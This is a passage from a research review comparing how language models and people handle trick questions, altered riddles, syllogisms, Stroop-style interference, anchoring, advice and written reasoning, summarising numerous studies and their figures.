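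In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave well-known trick questions to the latest commercial models and no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported.

### Better intuition or familiar questions

Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT models had "well-developed intuition", which let them solve the problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers could only guess where this intuition came from. Model size was an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training a GPT-3 model for conversation. The extra training on human feedback might have helped, or the models might have seen enough similar questions to learn how to answer them.

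The researchers had written new questions so that a model couldn't recite an answer it had seen in training, a problem known as contamination. New wording prevents recitation, but a model can still have learned the pattern behind the questions. In another part of the study, the researchers showed how little it takes to learn one. They put solved examples in front of each question and watched GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy rise:

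- On the jacket-type questions it went from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. The shortcut is to repeat the time given in the question.
- On the doubling questions it went from 12 to 92 percent after seven. Here the shortcut is to subtract one from the total time.
- On the bat-and-ball type it went from 0 to 78 percent after thirty. This shortcut takes more arithmetic: subtract the price difference from the total, then halve the result.

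The model needed more examples to learn harder shortcuts. A model that has learned to repeat the time given in the question will answer the jacket problem correctly without understanding why four people take as long as seven. If ChatGPT's training data contained many such questions, it could have learned the same shortcuts.

This explanation fits the semantic illusions less well, as Hagendorff and colleagues point out, because no single formula covers questions as different as one about Gaudí's church and one about a whale's gills. Still, ten or more solved examples raised GPT-3's score on them from 18 percent to over 64 percent. The examples may only have taught it to expect a false assumption. Telling it to check the question for invalid assumptions, without giving any examples, raised the score to 54 percent. People often let a small slip pass to keep a conversation moving, and the researchers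 suggest that a model may reasonably do the same. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training chatbots to correct their users.

Familiarity affects people's scores too. Weatherhead and colleagues also used four published trick questions, and between 41 and 75 percent of their participants had seen each one before. People gave the tempting wrong answer 16 percent of the time on questions they recognised and 34 percent on questions they didn't. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because people who have come across such puzzles may be better at them anyway.

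Good intuition is compatible with familiarity, because human experts also build their intuitions through practice. How well a learned response generalizes is more important. A model that has learned how doubling works should answer differently when a question no longer involves doubling, while one that has learned only to subtract one from the total will still do so. To tell them apart, researchers keep the familiar wording but change the problem so that it has a different answer.

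### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, altered the arithmetic questions from the Hagendorff study. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and asked them to think step by step. In one set, they replaced doubling with growth by the same amount each day, so an outbreak that infects a whole city in 6 days has infected half of it after 3. The average score fell from 87 percent on the original questions to 12.5 percent on the altered ones. In about half of their wrong answers, the models used the old method and reached the old answer, which would be 5 days in this example.

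Halving the total is the tempting mistake in the original problem, but it gives the correct answer to the altered question, so a person who went with the first thing that came to mind would get it right. The models got it wrong by applying a correction that only the original problem needs.

The models did even worse on altered versions of bat-and-ball problems. The new questions asked about distances, but the routes to two places shared a stretch, so adding the distances gave the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 99 to 1.5 percent, and in 96 percent of the wrong answers the models had added the distances anyway. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview averaged only 10 percent accuracy across all the altered sets, although it did well when only the numbers changed. The human comparison is limited because it included only five colleagues from the researchers' laboratory, who each answered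 a fifth of the questions.

Later studies extended the method to riddles and logic puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues turned 25 famous puzzles into 149 altered versions, many of them trivial to solve. In one, a man has to measure out 4 litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly 4 litres. Models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best of them on the altered versions, OpenAI's o3, scored 60 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54 percent.

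Some of those errors may come from badly worded questions. In a classic puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. The models still answered 3/4, but one wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That could be a sensible correction of a muddled sentence, and a careful human might do the same.

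*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used cleaner pairs, each made up of a real riddle and an altered version. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers wrote 30 pairs and put every question ten times to each of nine models. They asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and report that no model used a thinking mode.

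On average, the models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly, but only 50.7 percent of the plain questions worded like riddles. The 100 human participants did better on the plain questions (80.5 percent) than on the riddles (50.5 percent). Of the models' errors on the plain questions, 91 percent came from treating them as trick questions.

To check which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of every riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The last column of the table gives the share of riddles each model completed almost exactly.

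| Who answered | Real riddles correct | Plain questions correct | Riddles nearly memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| People | 51% | 81% | Not tested |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to correctly answer the plain version, which has the trick removed. This is good evidence that contamination raises scores on the original riddles. But a model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always misapply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it usually answered the plain versions correctly.

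The models could also be making a reasonable guess that the questioner wants a trick answer, because nearly every question of this form on the internet has one. Fascendini and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the models are still going by how the question looks rather than what it requires. People saw the same wording and mostly took it literally. The comparison between people and models is less even on the real riddles, though, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised.

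Avena and colleagues found a similar effect with paradoxes of probability. They tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning. Nearly all the models did very well on the classic versions, but average performance fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers disguised the problems. Their most revealing item reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times out of three.

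In the altered game, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host could have opened either sheep's door and would have revealed the ordinary one only half the time. The first door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay, but several models said to switch.

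### Believable conclusions in logic problems

An altered puzzle may be harder or stranger than the original, so a lower score isn't always due to the model defaulting to the familiar answer. Logic problems allow a more controlled comparison. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from them, whether or not the statements are true. Researchers can therefore vary validity and believability separately.

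Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give this example of a valid argument with a false conclusion: "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." This argument is invalid but has a true conclusion: "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines." Both are conflict items, because the tempting answer differs from the correct one. In a no-conflict item, such as a valid argument with a true conclusion, the two answers agree. A model that can't do logic should do badly on both kinds of item, while a model that judges validity by whether the conclusion is believable should do badly only on conflict items.

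The first large study of this in language models was *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), later published in a journal (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). It compared people and models on three tasks. On simple inferences between sentences, the content made little difference. On syllogisms, believable conclusions biased both people and models. The third task was the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. People and models both did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary, but people did much worse than large models and made different mistakes. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond.

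Bertolazzi and colleagues followed this up with 1,280 syllogisms and ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the content effect as the average advantage that believability gives when it points the right way:

content effect = ½ [(*A*(valid, believable) − *A*(valid, unbelievable)) + (*A*(invalid, unbelievable) − *A*(invalid, believable))]

Here *A* is the model's accuracy on each type of argument. A content effect of 0 means believability makes no difference, and 1 means it determines every answer. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B got 100 and 98 percent of the two kinds of no-conflict item right but only 61 and 67.5 percent of the conflict items. Its content effect was therefore ½ (0.39 + 0.31), or about 0.35. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to about 0.1, and in the newer Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.21 to below 0.02.

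The researchers then looked inside the models for the source of the bias. They averaged a model's internal state when it was about to answer "valid", subtracted the average for "invalid", and did the same for "true" and "false". The directions of the two differences had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the difference for truth to the model's internal state could change its answer about validity. Models in which the two directions were more similar also had larger content effects.

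In the two models studied most closely, the directions for truth and validity were about equally similar with and without written reasoning. So the chain of thought probably didn't work by separating truth from validity inside the model. It may have helped by adding an analysis of the argument to the text, which the model could then use in its final judgement.

Despite the bias, language models do learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, though these are entangled with knowledge about the world, according to work by Kim and colleagues cited in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, though even the largest made some human-like errors.

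At the end of 2025, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) still reported the content effect in most of the models tested. An international competition in 2026 scored entries on accuracy and content effect. The UFAL-CUNI team used a language model only to translate each argument into formal logic, and a theorem-proving program then judged whether the argument was valid. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced each argument to its abstract structure, which substantially weakened the content effect. If a model judges validity better once the content is removed, at least some of its original errors came from the content rather than from difficulty with the logic.

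### What a lure answer can show

A lure answer shows which mistake the model made, but not how quickly or automatically the model made it. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that people can reach a lure through careful but faulty reasoning. They thought GPT-3's lure answers were less ambiguous because it had answered without writing out any steps. That argument doesn't apply to models that reason before answering, such as o1-preview, which answered altered questions as if they were the originals, even after a long chain of thought.

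Weatherhead and colleagues found that thinking can make models more likely to give the lure, the wrong answer that a trick question invites. They had models answer eight trick questions while playing 150 fictional people, each with a stated personality and a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure in 2.3 percent of its answers with thinking off and 17.3 percent with thinking on. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figure rose from 1.1 to 12.7 percent.

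The models probably used the extra reasoning to work out what an unreflective person would say, which would make a lure given in character a deliberate imitation of a fast mistake. The correlation between scores on the published questions and scores on the new ones also supports this. It was only 0.36 in people but between 0.88 and 0.97 in the three models that gave lures in the full study, as if each character had a fixed policy of falling for tricks or not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no lures until a prompt told it that plausible wrong answers were part of playing the role correctly.

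The absence of lures is just as hard to interpret. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no lures in 1,200 answers with its reasoning turned off, so it can't have avoided them by deliberating in writing. The puzzles might have been in its training data, or it might have learned general shortcuts for them or worked out the answers within its forward passes. Half of the questions were newly assembled, and no data on how people answer them was public when the model was trained, but the puzzles themselves may already have been online.

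A correct answer also doesn't show how close the model came to giving the lure. Hagendorff and colleagues used a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token every time. Under that setting, a model that gives "5 cents" a probability of 51 percent and "10 cents" a probability of 49 percent will answer correctly on every run, and so will a model that gives "10 cents" no probability. Only the first model has a lure for reasoning to override, so researchers have to look at the probabilities as well as the answers to tell the two models apart.

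## Whether fast judgements resist instructions and advice

With a trick question, the model has to notice the trap itself. Psychologists have a stricter test of whether a response is automatic. They tell people in advance what to ignore, then check whether it still affects them. The best-known version is the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935. People see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. When the word "red" appears in green ink, they are slower to say "green" and make more mistakes (*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, 2025).

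People read the word even though the instruction is clear and reading it doesn't help them, so psychologists treat the resulting interference as the standard sign of an automatic process. People still usually give the right answer. *Pulse Focus* (2026) reports on 466 adults whose responses slowed by an average of 114 milliseconds when the word and ink colour conflicted, while their accuracy stayed above 95 percent.

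A forward pass runs through the same layers whether or not there is a conflict, so a direct answer has no counterpart to those 114 milliseconds. Researchers have to look for interference in the model's answers or in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, looked at the probabilities. In one example, the prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest". It then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The correct answer, or target, is "forest". The distractor is "hospital", which fits the usual meaning of "doctor". The margin between them is

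S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

where the logarithm is the natural one. A positive S means that the model prefers the target.

"Forest" might be more or less probable than "hospital" for reasons unrelated to doctors. Wang therefore made a control prompt by replacing "doctor", in both the definition and the question, with a word that has few associations, such as "class". The two possible answers stay the same. The interference is the amount of margin that the familiar word costs:

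Δ = S(neutral) − S(conflict)

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model from 2024, S averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so Δ was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

The model followed the glossary even with "doctor", giving "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", compared with about 17 million times with a neutral word. A positive Δ therefore doesn't mean the model disobeyed. Similarly, the word slows people down in the Stroop task, but they nearly always name the right ink colour.

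Wang repeated the test with 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 versions of open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average Δ was positive in all of them, ranging from 1.31 in the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. This means the familiar word cut the target's odds by a factor of about 4 to 15. The doctor example is therefore unusually strong. In roughly a fifth of cases, the familiar word made no difference or helped.

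If the interference comes from a habit, a stronger habit should produce more of it. To measure the habit, Wang asked for a word related to "doctor" without any glossary and recorded how strongly the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". For most kinds of redefinition, each extra unit of that preference, on the same logarithmic scale, added 0.15 to 0.20 units of interference. Stronger habits therefore interfered more, but the definition seems to have overcome most of their effect.

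Antonyms were the exception, as when "small" means "big" and the distractor is "tiny". The strength of the habit made no reliable difference for these pairs, and the average Δ was 1.16, compared with 3.97 for arbitrary pairs such as "doctor" and "forest". This complicates the comparison with people, because Wang considers antonyms the closest match to the Stroop task. The wording may partly explain the result, since the antonym questions asked for a synonym and the others asked for a related word.

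Δ may also include some priming. The neutral prompt never contains the word "doctor", and that word alone could make "hospital" more probable, regardless of the glossary. A further control could put "doctor" elsewhere in the prompt and keep the question about "class".

### Whether better models just follow the definition

Larger models in Wang's study showed somewhat less interference after controlling for other differences. Instruction training lowered the average Δ in the three pairs of models with 7 or 9 billion parameters (from 2.33 to 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B, for example) but raised it in the two pairs of smaller models.

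Some much newer models follow new definitions almost perfectly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that state a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95 percent. When the researchers removed the definition, both models went back to the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so the definition was changing their answers. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another recent model, followed the stated meaning only 63 percent of the time. These figures measure only final answers, so the old meaning might still take some probability away from the new one in Astra, as "hospital" did in the small Gemma model.

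The rest of the prompt can also weaken a definition's effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. For instance, if "letter" means "mouse", a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray should end with "letter". On average, the definition raised the probability of the newly correct word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the usual word from 18 to 2 percent.

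A single ordinary sentence after the definition, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word more probable again. A sentence that used the two words the opposite way round from the definition also reversed the preference. Without a definition, the extra sentence had almost no effect.

An automatic habit should persist despite an explicit instruction, as reading does in the Stroop task. Here the instruction easily changed the model's preference, and a sentence that didn't refer to the instruction changed it back. The model may have treated that sentence as evidence of what the user meant by the definition, which is often a sensible way to read a prompt.

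### Naming the colour and ignoring the word

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the Stroop task to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. Text has no ink, so each colour word came with a label giving its colour, and the model had to name the labelled colour and ignore the word. All but three of the models answered directly.

| | People | Models |
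|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Gave the word instead, when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Smaller models account for most of this difference. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only 4 percentage points more than it did in people, with a 95 percent interval from 3 points less to 14 points more. Only three of the nine showed a larger effect than people. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the whole set of models.

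The same nine models were better than people at holding back a response. In a task that required them to press for one colour and do nothing for another, the models never pressed when they shouldn't have, while people did so 21 percent of the time. However, people had to respond quickly, while the models had no time limit.

The text version also loses much of what makes the original Stroop task informative. People have far more practice at reading than at naming colours, and the original task makes the two conflict. A language model reads both the word and the label as text, so neither has an obvious advantage. A small model that answers with the word may simply have confused which one it was supposed to report. The researchers didn't give the text version to people, so nobody knows how much it would interfere with their answers.

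Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had earlier drawn the stronger conclusion that leading models of the time lacked executive control, which in people keeps attention on what a task requires. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, they found that the models failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. But people show the Stroop effect with a single word, and a failure that depends on a long list could also come from losing track of which colour belongs to which word.

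Models that accept images can take a test closer to the original. For *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images of colour words, 90 of them written in a colour that conflicted with the word. When told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, was right on 31 percent of the conflicting images. With a shorter prompt that asked for the ink colour without mentioning the word, it was right on 60 percent.

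The researchers suggest that the instruction to ignore the word may have drawn attention to it. Their follow-up with nine other wordings, five of which appear below, shows that this is at best a partial explanation.

| Main part of the instruction | Named the ink colour |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
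| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The two lowest scores came from instructions that never mention the written word. The model clearly could identify the ink colour, since it scored 97 percent with one wording. A person would understand all five instructions as the same task. The model's answer depended at least as much on how it interpreted the request as on any fixed tendency to read the word.

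Teker and colleagues found a more persistent preference for the written word in CLIP, an older model that matches images to descriptions instead of writing answers. When the word and the ink colour conflicted, CLIP picked the ink colour for only 20 percent of the images. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the colour words, it picked the ink colour 78 percent of the time. When they printed the nonsense word "zarp" and listed "zarp" among the possible colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. Matching the text in the picture to the text of the description may therefore explain the preference better than an automatic understanding of colour words.

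### Ignoring a number

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number just seen, even when there is no particular reason to think that number is right. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to disregard the number did not remove the effect, and neither did asking them for step-by-step reasoning or reflection.

Adding a second anchor worked better than telling GPT-4 to ignore the first one, an instruction that had left the anchor's influence in place. When one number was above the model's usual estimate and the other below it, the answer came out very close to that estimate.

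How much a model already knows can affect anchoring more than what it is told about the anchor. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and scored anchoring on a scale where 0 means no effect and about 1 means the model essentially repeats the anchor. The typical score was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Telling the model that this was an anchoring experiment slightly increased the effect.

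As the paper points out, the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it despite the warning may have been rational. The effect therefore may not be an automatic response that a warning can't stop, though it looks like one. People, by contrast, rely partly on an anchor even when they have some knowledge of their own. A better test would use facts that the model half knows, where the anchor could distort an estimate instead of supplying all of it.

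### Keeping an earlier answer

A model's own earlier answer can also act as a cue. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. Gemma had to reply in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. A second prompt then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent, and let it change its answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could control whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion.

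The conversation included Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They could still measure the model's confidence in that answer because they had recorded the probabilities behind it. Researchers couldn't hide a person's first answer from them in this way, because people remember what they said.

Gemma changed 32.5 percent of its first answers when they were hidden and 13.1 percent when it could see them. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview also kept an answer more often when they could see it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports a similar tendency to favour earlier choices in tests of 19 models.

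Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Gemma might have been copying the visible answer without looking at the question again. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers.
- Text in the prompt might simply outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, and the effect was about as large as before.
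- The model might favour any earlier answer. When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, it changed 33.2 percent of the answers it could see and 31.3 percent of the hidden ones, so the effect disappeared.

The researchers conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. Whatever the cause, the persistence depends on whether the model can see its last answer and on whom that answer is attributed to. A Type 1 process should run again whenever the same question triggers it, with or without a record of the last answer, but Gemma gave up its judgement very easily when the researchers hid that record.

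In fact, it gave up too easily. Suppose that the model thinks its answer has a probability *p* of being right, and an adviser with accuracy *a* chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability should then become

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If the model's initial confidence *p* is 0.8 and the advice's accuracy *a* is 0.7, opposing advice should lower its confidence to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. A drop that large would leave confidence at 0.37 in this example, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 10 percent more than it should have.

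With two options, an adviser who is right 50 percent of the time is only guessing, so the advice should not change *p*. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it was more likely than not to switch after such advice unless its confidence had been above 77 percent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential.

### What does change a direct answer

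In several of these experiments, a model's existing knowledge or beliefs affected how easily its answers could be changed. A strong association between "doctor" and "hospital" made a new definition less effective. Knowledge of a fact made gpt-oss-120B less susceptible to an anchor, and high confidence made Gemma less susceptible to bad advice. This resistance is a matter of degree, and people who rely on a model will often want it. A single process that weighs everything in the prompt against what the model has learned could produce all of these results. A defender of two processes can point out that Δ was positive on average in every model Wang tested, so a clear definition did not completely remove the familiar meaning's influence in any of them.

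Instructions worked best when they supplied something the model lacked. In a separate test by Wu and Xiao, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about invented workplace vocabularies, many of which gave familiar words new meanings. It got 70 percent right without definitions and 97 percent with them. When the model wrote its own definitions first, it got 71 percent right, because those definitions introduced nearly as many errors as they fixed. Definitions helped less with real contracts, where they corrected about half of the errors.

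Models do worse when they have to discover a new rule for themselves. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Models that answered without a chain of thought adapted poorly, and their accuracy fell as the task went on. Examples can replace an explicit rule. A few solved puzzles, for instance, taught GPT-3 to avoid the tempting answer.

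When a misleading cue causes the problem, the simplest remedy is to remove the cue. Hiding the first answer from Gemma did this, but also left the model more susceptible to bad advice. For models that grade other work, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recommends removing earlier scores from the prompt to avoid their influence, but doesn't test this. Asking a model to restate an anchor before answering may also help, though the result in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) wasn't statistically significant.

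Researchers can also edit a model's internal state instead of changing its prompt. In CLIP, Teker and colleagues subtracted the average pattern for one word or ink colour and added the pattern for another. Replacing the word's pattern moved CLIP's preference to the new word in every case, but replacing the colour's pattern worked only 37 percent of the time. The word was also the harder cue to stop CLIP from using, so a judgement that resists instructions can still be changed in other ways.

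Wang tried a more precise edit in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using redefinitions such as "small" meaning "big". Wang ran the neutral prompt, copied the model's internal state at three words (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the question), and inserted it at the same places in the conflict prompt. This restored between 92 and 106 percent of the lost margin. Two of those places are where the prompts differ, so the edit partly amounts to swapping one prompt for the other, which makes the result less surprising.

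In a variation on this edit, Wang kept the first and last of those states but took the one for the new meaning from an unrelated item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin was smaller than with no edit. The score for the familiar answer dropped, but the score for the correct answer dropped further. Weakening the old meaning was therefore not enough for these models to follow a new definition, because they had to retain the new meaning.

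## Whether written reasoning overrides the first answer

Even when a warning doesn't change someone's first answer, thinking the question through may. Psychologists measure how often this happens by asking people the same question twice. In the two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011, people answer once under time pressure or while keeping something else in mind, and then again without any constraint. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) explains that if intuition comes first and deliberation can replace it, the changes between the two answers should show which choices were intuitive and which were deliberate.

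The main weakness of the method is that people like to be consistent, so some will stand by a quick answer they would not have given if they'd had time to think. Researchers can check for this by asking a separate group for only the considered answer.

An experimenter can ask a language model for its direct answer and its reasoned answer in separate conversations, so that the model can't keep its first answer just because it can see it, as Gemma did. But a model reasoning in a new conversation may never consider the answer it would have given directly, unlike a person in a two-response experiment, who has just given a first answer and can reconsider it. A different answer after reasoning is therefore not always an override.

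### Counting corrections and spoilings

Reasoning can change many answers without changing accuracy, for example by turning ten wrong answers into right ones (corrections) and ten right answers into wrong ones (spoilings). In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) counted corrections and spoilings separately. They gave 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each model answered under two prompts, one requiring a single letter with no reasoning and the other a long analysis before the answer.

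Suppose a model's direct answers have accuracy *A*. It corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

gain = (1 − *A*)*c* − *Aw*

For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, *A* was 0.539, *c* was 0.299 and *w* was 0.328. Corrections added 13.8 percentage points and spoilings subtracted 17.7, so reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 3.9 points. The table shows six of the models, nearly all from 2024, and only QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model.

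| Model | Direct answers correct | Reasoned answers correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 35% | 35% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 81% | 82% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 54% | 50% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 80% | 81% | 34% | 7% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 78% | 84% | 47% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78% | 86% | 55% | 6% |

Larger models changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than smaller models did, but they corrected only slightly more of their wrong answers. QwQ, which was trained to reason, corrected over half of its wrong answers.

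In the smallest models, much of the change between answers could come from guessing twice rather than from reasoning overriding the first answer. If a model's two answers were unrelated, its correction rate would equal the accuracy of its reasoned answers, and its spoiling rate would equal their error rate. The smallest Llama model would then correct 35 percent and spoil 65 percent, which is not far from the actual 29 and 53 percent. A useful baseline would be how often a model's answer changes between two direct prompts with different wording.

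Yang and colleagues treat direct accuracy as a measure of the model's knowledge and the gain as a measure of its reasoning. But models can also do arithmetic and combine facts in a single pass, so direct accuracy can reflect some reasoning too. They also compared two models' internal states under the two prompts and found that the early layers were similar and the later ones differed. They concluded that knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. However, the models respond to one prompt with a single letter and to the other with a long explanation, and this alone might explain the difference in the later layers.

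*Thinker* (2025) comes closer to the human procedure by training a model to revise its own first answer. The model gives a fast answer, checks it, works out a new one if the check fails, and then summarises the successful reasoning. On mathematics benchmarks, the fast answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 26.75 percent accurate when training included the summary step and 24.84 percent accurate when it did not. Practice at summarising slow reasoning may therefore improve a model's fast answers, much as practice improves an expert's intuition.

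### Whether more reasoning means less bias

If written reasoning works like human deliberation, a model that reasons more should show less of the bias that psychologists attribute to fast thinking. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), Obada Kraishan tested this by varying the amount of reasoning.

The experiment used 30 short descriptions of management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each had a control version and a version with an added influence that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale with 7 or 11 options, ten times for each version and setting. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing reasoning models with counterparts that didn't reason, and requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. This came to 12,350 calls in all. The bias score is

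*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1)

where μ_T is the average answer with the influence, μ_C is the average without it, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction usual for people. For example, if an irrelevant high number raises the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16. A score of 0 means that the influence had no effect.

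A model may use far fewer reasoning tokens than the limit an experimenter requests, or it may exceed that limit. Kraishan therefore recorded the realised reasoning tokens, the number each model actually used. The table gives the averages per call.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
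| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Plotting bias against the requested limit would suggest that GPT-5.1 had done three different amounts of reasoning when it had done only one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to, so the study left out their results at a limit of zero and used related non-reasoning models for comparison. It then measured how the size of the bias, ignoring its direction, changed with each doubling of the tokens actually used.

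Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of these models. In all four families, average bias was slightly higher with reasoning than without it. In GPT-5.1, for example, it was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. Across the families, bias averaged 0.031 higher with reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no real difference. Bias also didn't reliably fall as the number of tokens grew. It rose slightly in GPT-5.1, but that model had in effect only one amount of reasoning, so this result just repeats the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

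Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. The table gives the average scores across all the models and settings.

| Bias | What it looks like in people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number just seen | +0.163 |
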